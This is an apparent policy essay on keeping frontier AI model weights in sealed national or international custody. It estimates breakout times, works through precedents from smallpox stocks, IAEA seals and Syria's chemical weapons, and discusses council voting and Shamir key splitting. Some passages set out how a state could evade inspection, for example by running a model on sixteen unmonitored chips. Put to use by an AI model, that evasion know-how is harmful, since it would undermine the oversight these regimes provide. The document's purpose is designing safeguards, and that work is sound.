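Suppose A decides to open Osprey and has engineers, sixteen chips and the right software ready. Osprey has a trillion weights and takes up one terabyte. Nobody seems to have published loading times for such a case, so the times here are estimates.

In the easiest case for A, the file is on a fast drive and a 10-gigabit line runs from the vault to the chips. The transfer takes 13 minutes, and A can decrypt the file as it arrives. Two eight-chip servers then each load half the file, which takes less than two minutes at 5 gigabytes per second. Allowing for mishaps, Osprey could be working half an hour after the seal is broken. If the vault uses tape, has no data line and is an hour's drive from the nearest suitable chips, A needs about two hours.

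| Time since the seal broke | Country A | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Takes the storage out of the safe | Receive the alarm |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | Starts running Osprey | Telephone A's officials, who blame a faulty sensor |
| 24 hours | Has used Osprey for most of a day and copied it to other sites | May enter a suspected site, if the council called an inspection at once |
| 36 hours | Has to acknowledge a complaint made at the start | Discuss sanctions |
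| 5 days | Has to explain itself | Can ask the council to rule |

The draft sets the deadlines from 24 hours onwards, and all of them fall after Osprey is running. Shortening them wouldn't help much, because even an inspector standing in the vault can't prevent A's police from taking the tape. A's rivals also can't restore the old position by making A put the tape back, because A needs only one copy and, at 13 minutes each, could have made more than a hundred on the first day.

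Inspection therefore gives notice that the weights are being used but doesn't prevent their use. That notice can still be very useful. Country C could warn its banks and power companies within minutes to expect attacks, and it could have its own sealed model running within an hour or two of deciding to. As with a hidden copy, the prospect of C running its model deters A only if that model is about as good as Osprey.

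All this assumes the alarm works. If inspectors learn about the break-in only on their next monthly visit, A may have had sole use of Osprey for weeks. Rivals should care more about a reliable alarm than about almost anything else in the procedure, including the strength of the safe.

### Sixteen chips

A could also run Osprey on a cluster that inspectors have no duty to monitor. The draft requires monitoring only if a cluster's computing speed or memory exceeds that of sixteen H100s. A cluster of exactly sixteen is therefore exempt, and at 80 gigabytes per H100 it has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Osprey's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, which leaves 280 for the temporary data the model builds up as it works.

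The result depends on how compactly A stores the weights:

| Bytes per weight | Size of Osprey | H100s needed to hold the weights | Fits under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 | No |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 | Yes |

Storing each weight in half a byte usually makes a model somewhat worse, but using one byte reduces quality only slightly. Developers rarely publish the size of their models, so a real frontier model might also be several times larger than Osprey. A model with three trillion weights would need 38 chips at one byte per weight, and inspectors would be entitled to see those chips. Moonshot advises using 64 chips for Kimi K3, which also suggests that a cluster this small would be slow and awkward for the biggest models.

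Scher and colleagues chose the limit with training in mind, and they accept that it may have to come down, perhaps to eight H100s. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the half-byte version of Osprey but not the one-byte version. Small clusters are also hard to find. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. At sixteen chips a copy, 10,000 chips could run 625 copies of Osprey and 1,000 could run 62.

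Lowering the limit would make small-scale use easier to catch, but it would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection. The draft forbids the owners of small clusters to use them for prohibited training but lets them run existing models freely. Even if the limit stays the same, a custody agreement should ban running a sealed model on any number of chips, so that a whistleblower who sees it happen has a violation to report.

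### The smallpox stocks

The smallpox virus is the closest precedent for two rivals keeping something dangerous at home under outside inspection. The World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed in 1980 that the disease was gone. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes the 1981–1986 programme to carry out the policies WHO members had agreed. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up, and by 1984 only two still had permission to keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose stock later moved to the Vector laboratory in Siberia.

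This arrangement was meant to be temporary. According to WHO, its member states decided in 1996 to have the smallpox stocks destroyed in June 1999, but then allowed more time for research, and did so again in 2002. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that in 2007 they asked for a major review of the research, to be discussed in 2011. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported a heated debate in 2011 between the United States and Russia, which wanted to keep the virus for research, and other countries that wanted it destroyed. Iran led the opposition to an American and Russian plan to postpone the decision until 2016, and MyJoyOnline's *smallpox decision deferred again* reports that the meeting settled on 2014. The 2014 meeting didn't set a date for destruction either.

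A few weeks after that meeting, on 1 July 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus from around the 1950s. The room belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, which had no permission to hold the virus and didn't know it had any. For three decades, the United States had told the world in good faith that its only stock was in Atlanta. Tests at the CDC found live virus in two of the vials, and the CDC destroyed all six in February 2015 with WHO observers present.

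The Soviet Union's record was worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, has described how the country secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the two authorised holders of the virus.

The smallpox virus stocks still exist, thirty years after the decision to destroy them. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, a body set up in 1999 oversees all research with the live virus and the inspections of both laboratories. In 2024, members of WHO's executive board were still asking for regular inspections, according to a report quoted in People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*. WHO last inspected the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May 2026. It found nothing that needed immediate correction but listed areas for improvement and asked for a follow-up plan.

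The history of the smallpox stocks shows that rival powers can tolerate inspection of a dangerous stock for decades, even when relations between them are very bad. A temporary stock can easily become permanent, because the holders always have one more research project and nobody can make them finish. An agreement on weights should therefore say what happens if the parties never agree on an end date. Stocks can also be lost by accident. If a government can lose track of smallpox vials in a refrigerator in Bethesda, an AI company can certainly lose track of a checkpoint on a backup server. States may also cheat deliberately, as the Soviet Union did with its smallpox programme, and inspecting a declared stock reveals nothing about what the same state does elsewhere.

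WHO's smallpox inspections are a poor model for inspecting weights. The teams come every two years, which would be far too long an interval for weights, and they mostly check that the virus can't escape and that thieves can't get in. They aren't meant to catch the host government taking some of the virus.

A sealed model could also be more tempting to use than stored smallpox. Smallpox would spread back to the country that released it, and it earns its keepers no money, so neither government gives up much by leaving it in the freezer. A sealed model could be worth billions of dollars a year to its owner and might give its government a military advantage. The uneventful history of the two declared smallpox stocks probably makes national custody look safer than it would be for weights.

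### When the host breaks the seals

Countries that host nuclear inspectors have sometimes withdrawn their cooperation. On 12 December 2002, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor at Yongbyon and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. Ten days later it was cutting the seals itself, and by the end of the month it had expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. Iran gave the IAEA about a week's warning before it broke seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, and in June 2022 it took down 27 cameras within days of telling the agency. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 ever since the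 attacks. *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr plant. Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring confuses the victim with the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

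North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, almost four years after it cut the seals. Diplomats had that time to respond, though they used it poorly. With Osprey, the equivalent interval might be half an hour, so an agreement that relies on the host to announce its intentions depends on the host's goodwill.

The Iranian case also shows how force can damage an inspection system. If C bombed A's vault to stop a breakout, it would destroy the declared tape, the seal and probably any chance of further inspections, but not any copies A had already moved. C would then know less about Osprey than before the attack.

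### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A state that intends to break out has good reason to wear inspection down first, so that a real break-in looks like one more technical fault. Rivals should watch for these signs:

- **The signal drops out for a quarter of an hour or more.** That is long enough to copy the file, and the fingerprint will still match afterwards. One such gap may be bad luck, but several in a year call for a full investigation and a new seal under constant guard.
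- **The host reclassifies the site.** If the vault becomes a military facility, or A asks for automatic devices to replace resident inspectors, the people best placed to notice a break-in are about to leave.
- **Inspectors have trouble getting in.** Late visas and objections to particular inspectors are early forms of this. A later form is a site that the host has declared but won't show. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a plant at Isfahan in 2025 and still hasn't let the agency inspect it.
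- **Chips go missing in small lots.** Inspectors should worry about late registers, "broken" chips that nobody saw destroyed, and a run of purchases that each stop at fifteen or sixteen.
- **Osprey's old engineers disappear from view.** Running the model again takes people who know its software. If several of them join the same government office and stop turning up for interviews, somebody may be getting a team ready.
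- **Complaints go unanswered.** The draft allows five days for an explanation. If replies regularly take a month, or the council blocks every challenge inspection, A has learned that an alarm has no consequences.

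## Handing the weights to an international authority

Under national custody, country A can be running Osprey half an hour after it breaks the seal. Under international custody, an authority created by several states stores Osprey's weights in a vault in country B, and A deletes every copy it has declared, so it no longer has a declared copy to run. A's rivals can then worry less about the declared copy, but they now have to worry about the authority.

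### Moving the file

No international body has taken possession of a frontier model, so the procedure below is a sketch, but most of its parts are ordinary practice in data storage or arms control.

The parties first have to decide which files to move. Osprey's declaration listed 74 files, most of them checkpoints. Together they take up about 72 terabytes, excluding the extra data developers save to resume training, and would fill four tape cartridges, which fit in a briefcase. But the authority has little reason to accept all 74. Checkpoints are mostly useful for studying how a model developed or training it further, and nobody needs them to run the finished model. A could delete them and hand over only the finished model and whichever variants it values, which would leave the authority fewer files to count and guard.

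A's engineers then encrypt the file on a computer that both sides have examined, just as they would for national custody. This time A can't keep the key, or it would have a veto over every later use. In the simplest arrangement, the authority holds the key in a different building from the tape. (Negotiators could also split the key, or even divide the weights themselves among several holders, as the research group Forethought has proposed.)

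Couriers from both A and C should accompany the tape. The key should travel separately, so that anyone who stole the tape would get only an encrypted file. Sending a spare tape by another route protects against an accident.

When the tape arrives, the authority's staff recalculate the encrypted file's fingerprint. A match shows that the file is the one that left country A, but not that the key works. With a wrong key, the authority would be storing a file it couldn't read. Staff should therefore decrypt the file once, on an ordinary computer without AI chips, and compare the decrypted file's fingerprint with the one inspectors recorded when A declared the model. They should then destroy that computer's drives.

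A should delete its own copies only after this. If A deleted them first and the tape turned out to be damaged, Osprey's owner would lose a very expensive model. When A and C are both giving up models, each will want the other to delete first. They could both deposit encrypted copies, wait until the authority has checked them all, and then delete the originals on the same day.

To witness the deletion, inspectors should watch A shred the drives, because an ordinary erase command can miss old data in a solid-state drive's spare areas. This is tedious work. If Osprey had run on 2,000 servers with eight drives each, there would be 16,000 drives to shred, plus those holding backups and any copies in foreign data centres. Even then, the authority can't promise C that it holds the only copy of Osprey.

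The vault can follow the design for national custody, with no AI chips and no data line apart from the seal's signal. A second vault in another country would protect the weights against loss from fire or flood. An extra encrypted copy adds little risk as long as the key is kept elsewhere.

### Staff

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe strict personnel rules for an international AI laboratory. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and continuing "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for leaking secrets and would have to agree not to work on similar projects after leaving.

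An international authority would struggle to carry out these checks. It has no police force or intelligence service, so it would have to ask an applicant's home country whether the applicant is trustworthy. A country that wanted an agent inside the vault would vouch for the applicant regardless.

Governments and individuals have exploited international bodies in this way before. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

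An international authority can use its guards' divided loyalties to protect the weights. If nobody may enter the vault without one guard from A, one from C and one from a country friendly to neither, guards from rival countries would have to conspire to carry out an inside theft. This rule wouldn't work in a laboratory, where researchers need to use the models every day, but vault staff may open the safe only a few times a year. A guard could still tell a foreign government where the cameras are, so the authority should assume that capable intelligence services know the building's layout.

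### Who votes on use

The agreement must also say who can permit the model's use and how many votes that requires. Suppose fifteen states sit on the authority's council. A and its allies have six seats, C and its allies have five, and four states belong to neither side. Each side votes as a bloc.

| Votes needed to open Osprey | Can A's side do it without C's? | Can both sides do it without the other four states? |
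|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | Yes, with two of the four | Yes |
| 10 (two-thirds) | Yes, with all four | Yes |
| 12 (four-fifths) | No | No, they need one of the four |
| 15 (unanimity) | No | No, they need all four |

In this hypothetical council, a four-fifths majority is the most attractive voting rule. It gives each side a veto, and gives the unaligned states one too if they vote together. Unanimity would let any single member withhold its vote until it was granted a favour.

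*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the problem of voting in its critique of a proposed consortium led by the United States and China. The critic asks how the two would settle disagreements if they were the only voting members, and whether either would let other countries break a tie if those countries voted too. This problem is hard for a consortium, which has to keep deciding which kinds of AI training to allow, but easier for a vault, because the model stays locked up if the council deadlocks, as everyone agreed at the start.

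Deadlock would be much worse if A were caught running a hidden copy and C wanted its own model back. Under the four-fifths rule, A's five allies could block the return even if A had no vote. Returning weights after a breach therefore needs a different rule. The accused state could lose its vote and a simple majority of the other fourteen could decide. C's side would then need the votes of three of the four unaligned states. C would probably prefer an automatic return as soon as inspectors confirm a breach, because a council can take weeks to vote and C would need a decision within hours.

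"Use" also needs a definition. Checking the tape's fingerprint is maintenance and shouldn't need a vote. If the council lets a medical project query Osprey, staff could run the model on a few chips in a separate building, return only its answers, and destroy the working copy afterwards. Giving a member state its own copy is far more serious, because the authority can never be sure of getting it back. Destroying the model is just as irreversible, so both should need more votes than supervised use.

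### What existing proposals would hold

The proposals closest to this arrangement mainly concern building or supervising new models. None sets out a plan for storing old ones securely, so their arguments support international custody only by extension.

Hausenloy and colleagues go furthest towards international custody of weights. Their proposed organisation, MAGIC, would be the only one in the world allowed to train models above a threshold (they suggest 10^24 FLOP), so it would hold every new model above that threshold. It would start by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant those at GPT-4's level, so it would need copies of those too. The paper gives no procedure for collecting them and leaves open whether companies could keep the originals. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal, including MAGIC's isolation from outside networks, and adds regular tests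 for weaknesses.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which Belfield wrote in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, assigns inspection and custody to separate bodies. An International AI Agency would harmonise national rules and check compliance, so it wouldn't need to store any weights. A partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies would train frontier models at shared, heavily guarded sites and would presumably hold the resulting weights. The partnership would eventually absorb the remaining projects, and perhaps their older models too.

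China would be outside that partnership, so Beijing would see the allied project as a rival's store of weights. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", partly because of the risk of espionage and model theft. That judgement is about building new models together. Storing old ones requires less cooperation, since neither side has to show the other how it trains them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the two countries could and could not verify.

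The most recent proposal is "Plan A", from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents this year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and a consortium of governments then steers AI development. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would still train and host the models, but in licensed data centres called "whitesites", which both governments could audit. The consortium would supervise the weights without taking possession of them.

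Apart from the weights, Plan A is extremely open. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a regime in which anyone can see roughly what an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments, but the weights are secured even from AI researchers. Guards would search people leaving a whitesite for USB drives, and the data lines would be so slow that sending the weights out would take decades.

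That last safeguard would be difficult to combine with a commercial service, though not with a vault, which has no customers. For Osprey's one terabyte to take twenty years to transfer, the line could carry no more than about 13 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem from the early 1990s. At 200 characters of text a second per customer, it could serve about eight customers at once. The equivalent line for a model a hundred times larger could serve about 800, still far too few for a popular product.

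Plan A also needs equipment that can check what the chips in a whitesite are computing. *Introducing Plan A* says this is one or two years away. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December survey whose writer disclaims expertise, agrees that it isn't ready to deploy. A vault could open sooner, since tape, seals and fingerprints already exist, but it would do nothing about hidden chips. Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had two million chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 30,000, enough to run 1,875 hidden copies of Osprey on sixteen chips each.

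Some arguments for these proposals do not apply to a body that only stores weights. MAGIC and Plan A offer member states medical breakthroughs and a share of the wealth that AI produces, but those benefits come from using the models. A storage body would have much less to offer. A poor country that might join MAGIC in the hope of new medicines would have only safety as a reason to join.

### What transfer would gain

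After a transfer, no state can quietly reopen its own deposit. A's government could still order its engineers to run Osprey, but they would need either a copy that A had hidden or the one in country B. The transfer changes the declared copy from the easiest one for A to use to one of the hardest. This matters most to C when Osprey is well ahead of C's own models.

If A did send soldiers to take Osprey back, nobody could mistake what had happened. When a seal fails in A's own building, officials can blame a faulty sensor for a day or two while other governments argue. They can't explain away a raid on an international vault in another country. An obvious breach makes it easier for governments to agree on sanctions, and A would know this in advance. (Country B's own police are a different problem, since they are already there.)

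However, the responsible country would be obvious only if it used open force. A hacker or a bribed technician might copy the weights without setting off an alarm. If the authority noticed the theft at all, it might spend months working out which country was responsible, partly because its staff would come from a dozen countries.

States without frontier models would also gain a say. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, and argues that mid-sized economies can't catch up individually. It proposes that they build frontier AI together. That would cost far more than a seat on a custody council. In the fifteen-member example, the four unaligned states could stop A and C from opening Osprey even if the two rivals agreed.

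Existing proposals differ on how much influence these countries should have. Hausenloy and colleagues consider membership a way for states that would otherwise be "sidelined" to influence AI development, but they propose no voting rule. *Introducing Plan A* makes other countries observers with less than a real vote, and treats even that as a nice gesture rather than a necessity. A custody agreement could give small states more influence with little disadvantage to the great powers, because letting small states keep a model locked doesn't let them run it.

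### How secure the vault would be

Discussions of theft usually rely on a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. A company at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and SL5 their highest-priority ones. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, and suggested that the top two levels might require help from a country's intelligence services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights.

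Those assessments are now old, and companies may have improved since. RAND's scale doesn't seem to have a generally accepted successor. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies, the government's AI testing centre and federally funded research institutes agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. This suggests that even the United States has no agreed standard for an international vault to copy.

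If RAND is right that the authority would need government help, it has to choose which government to ask. The obvious choice is the host state, but its intelligence service would then know the vault's defences in detail. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that inspects chemical stocks, has relied on its host, the Netherlands. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

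Belfield ranks three ways of running a frontier AI project by security, with a national project first, an allied one second and a private one last. An authority that included both A and C would presumably rank below the allied project, since its members would be spying on one another. But the ranking covers projects that train models, and training requires thousands of chips, networks to connect them and researchers with access to the weights. A vault that has no network and is rarely opened gives attackers far fewer ways in. A well-run international vault might therefore be safer than a national laboratory in daily use, though probably not as safe as a major state's vault that is opened just as rarely.

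Putting many models in one place also increases how many a single theft could take. Suppose twelve companies own forty over-cap models between them. If each company keeps its own models and has an independent 2% chance of being robbed in a given year, there is a 21.5% chance that at least one is robbed. If an international vault holds all forty and has a 5% chance of being robbed, a theft is much less likely, but the thief may get all of the models.

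Which arrangement looks better in this invented case depends on how many of the models could do terrible damage. If all forty could, the vault's 5% is better than 21.5%. If only Osprey could, its owner's 2% is better than the vault's 5%. The authority could reduce the difference by using a separate key for each model and storing the keys in several places, so that a thief who stole all the tapes still couldn't read them.

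### An authority with the best models

A successful authority would hold models that nobody else may lawfully build. If it also had the keys and enough chips, it could run them, and it might become more capable than some of the governments it was supposed to serve. MAGIC would have this power by design, because it is meant to be the only developer of advanced AI. A custodian could gain it gradually, perhaps by asking for chips to test the models and then for researchers to interpret the tests.

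A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this objection more generally, arguing that any plan to avoid concentrating power has a close variant that concentrates it in whoever carries out the plan, and that those people have good reason to choose the variant. One of Plan A's authors replies in the same thread that the team tried hard to reduce this risk, mainly by spreading frontier AI across more companies and countries and letting the public see how developers train it.

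A simpler remedy is to give the authority very little ability to use the models it stores. Making forty models widely available would defeat the purpose of storing them. The founding treaty could give the keys to someone else and forbid the authority to own AI chips. It could also require members to renew the authority's mandate every few years, and settle in advance what happens to the models if they don't. A body of guards and archivists with no chips or keys would still have some bargaining power, since it could threaten to destroy the tapes, but it couldn't run Osprey.

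The critic's other complaint about Plan A is that it leaves governments to settle their disputes by pressure. In the scenario, the world bans practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe. Plan A's author replies that muddling through case by case would still be better than the present situation, and invites critics to suggest a better structure. That reply is reasonable for research that nobody can foresee, but weaker for a vault, because negotiators can foresee nearly all the important decisions and write the rules before anyone hands over a tape.

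The rules for what happens if the agreement fails deserve particular attention. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A estimates about a 48% chance of its deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A custody agreement would be narrower and perhaps sturdier, but its designers should still expect that someone may have to close the vault during a crisis, when the members no longer trust one another.

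### Syria's chemical weapons

The closest precedents for such a transfer involve chemical weapons. In 2016, under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a Danish ship took Libya's last stock of chemical weapon ingredients to Germany for destruction. Syria had given up a larger stock two years earlier, in much harder conditions. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria should give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

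The OPCW and the United Nations supervised the removal of Syria's chemicals during the country's civil war. Syrian forces drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. The last load left on 23 June 2014, more than four months late. Albania had refused to have the chemicals destroyed on its soil, so an American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous ones aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. Plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest.

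Negotiators can take some encouragement from this, because a hostile government handed over a dangerous stock within a year, under foreign supervision and during a war. But the operation was less like custody than it first appears. Nobody intended to keep the chemicals, so the OPCW never had to run a permanent store, vote on their use or decide when to return them. Albania's refusal also suggests that finding a country B may take longer than designing its vault.

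Syria hadn't declared everything. OPCW inspectors found gaps and contradictions in its declaration from 2014 onwards, and Syria amended it repeatedly without settling their doubts. In April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than eighty people, and United Nations and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but inspectors still couldn't find what was missing.

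Inspectors began to find Syria's undeclared chemical weapons only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. An OPCW team that went to Syria in May 2026 found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, and a large quantity of documents (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "momentous discovery". By September, the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's state news agency reported in October that the new government had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). On 24 November, the OPCW's director-general commended Syria's cooperation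 (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

The inspectors had good reason to suspect a hidden stock for more than a decade, but they found it only when a new government let them. Such a stock can also remain after the government that hid it has fallen. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warns that any remaining weapons could fall into the wrong hands. If A's government collapsed, a hidden copy of Osprey would be easier to carry away than an aerial bomb, and whoever took it could make more copies.

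Removing 1,300 tonnes of Syria's weapons did a lot of good even though Syria kept some back, because a smaller stock can kill fewer people. A partial handover of weights may not reduce the danger at all. If A gives up 73 of Osprey's 74 files but hides the finished model, it keeps all of Osprey's abilities and can make as many copies as it likes. C should therefore treat the transfer as settling what happens to the declared copies, and should insist that inspectors keep searching for others afterwards.

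Syria's documents also suggest a change to the deletion procedure. Before A shreds its drives, it should give the authority its storage logs, backup records and lists of who had access. A future government might want to help inspectors trace a missing copy, and it couldn't do that if those records had been destroyed with the drives.

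## Dividing control so that no single holder can open the weights

An international authority that guards Osprey but can't decrypt it has little power to abuse. Somebody else then has to hold the key, and giving it to one government would give that government sole control. Splitting the key among several states avoids this, because a set number of them must cooperate to open the file. The location of the encrypted file then matters less, since Osprey could stay in country A or go to the vault in country B without giving either country a usable model.

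### How to split a key

Giving each of two states half of the key's digits is a crude method, because each half makes the rest easier to guess and losing either half loses the key. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, avoided both problems with simple geometry.

Two points determine a straight line. Suppose Osprey's key is 42. The engineers pick a random slope, say 5, and draw the line y = 42 + 5x, which crosses the vertical axis at 42. Country A gets the point (1, 47), country C gets (2, 52), and country D gets (3, 57).

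Any two holders can now find the key. A and D see that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 a step, so one step back from 47 it must cross the axis at 42. A alone has a single point, and lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere, so A can learn nothing about the key from its share. The engineers could give points to as many more holders as they liked, and any two would still be enough.

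If three holders have to agree, the engineers draw a parabola instead, which takes three points to determine. The general rule, called k-of-n, lets any k of n holders open the file. It uses a curve of the form

q(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where S is the key and the engineers choose the other coefficients at random. Holder number i receives q(i). Any k holders can work out the whole curve and read off S, its value at x = 0. With k − 1 shares, every possible key remains equally likely. Strictly, that is true only if the sums wrap around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around at twelve, so real systems do the arithmetic that way.

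Padlocks would be impractical for dividing control among many holders. Shamir cites a puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists, but no fewer, must be able to open a cabinet. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

No amount of computing power helps a thief who has too few shares. The file's encryption is less certain to hold, because a thief could copy the file today and decrypt it if someone later breaks the cipher. Negotiators who worry about this could apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves. A share is no bigger than the data it protects, so each of five holders would keep one terabyte of apparently random numbers, which fits on one tape cartridge.

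### How many holders should have to agree

Raising k makes a wrongful opening less likely, but it also makes it easier for a few holders to keep the file shut. Suppose five states hold one share each. Each has a 10% chance of betraying its share, because a spy steals it or the government misuses it. Each also has a 10% chance of refusing to help or losing its share. These figures are invented, and for now the five states behave independently. The chance of at least k betrayals among n holders is then

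P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. The file stays shut if at least n − k + 1 holders refuse or lose their shares.

| Rule | Chance of enough betrayals to open the file | Chance that the file can't be opened |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
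| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A 3-of-5 split is more than ten times better than a single holder at protecting against both theft and loss. Shamir recommends this pattern, in which n = 2k − 1, for protecting keys against both.

The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrongful opening is compared with a blocked one. With these probabilities, 3-of-5 has the lowest expected harm as long as a wrongful opening is no more than nine times as harmful. Above that, 4-of-5 is better, until the ratio reaches 729 and 5-of-5 becomes the best choice. For a dangerous model, the ratio could easily exceed nine. A blocked file also doesn't undermine the cap, which was meant to keep such models out of use.

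One argument for a high k, the number of holders who must agree, comes from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, recounts how the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because he believed war had begun. Three officers had to agree, and one, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

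However, if a rule requires every holder's share, losing one share can lock the weights permanently. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the leading academic society in the field, split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three shares. One trustee lost his, and nobody could ever count the votes. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the society decided to hold the election again under a rule requiring only two of the three shares. Osprey's owner couldn't start over in the same way, because the cap would make it illegal to train Osprey again.

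The risk also grows over time, because a spy can collect shares one by one. If each holder has a 10% chance of betrayal every year, the spy has a 33% chance of holding three of the five shares after five years. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new random curve through the same key and issue new shares, which don't combine with the old ones. Doing this every year would cut the five-year risk to about 4%, provided the holders destroyed their old shares.

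### Holders who act together

States don't behave independently, and three of the five might be allies. If those three always act together and there is a 10% chance that they misuse their shares, a 3-of-5 rule fails 10% of the time. They can also block any opening by refusing together. The three then control the weights as a single holder would, and the other two states' shares make no difference. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), which uses Shamir's method to keep preferences private, states the condition that more than half of the parties must be honest and refuse to collude.

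Key holders' checks can fail together even if nobody conspires. In 2007, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Five separate checks should have caught the error. If the checks were independent and each missed one error in ten, all five would miss the same error once in 100,000 times. But the staff had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and each relied on somebody else to look. Key holders could make the same mistake if each assumes that the others have examined a request to open Osprey. They could also share a weakness if they all buy the same brand of safe.

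Negotiators should count the groups of holders that might act together before they count shares, because five shares spread over two alliances provide at most two independent decisions.

### Forethought's nine founders

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes split control on a much larger scale. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

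Nine countries would found the organization: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight 15% between them, with the rest set aside for other countries and investors. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

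If technically feasible, each founder would also receive an encrypted part of the weights, and two-thirds of the founders would be needed to decrypt the weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this.

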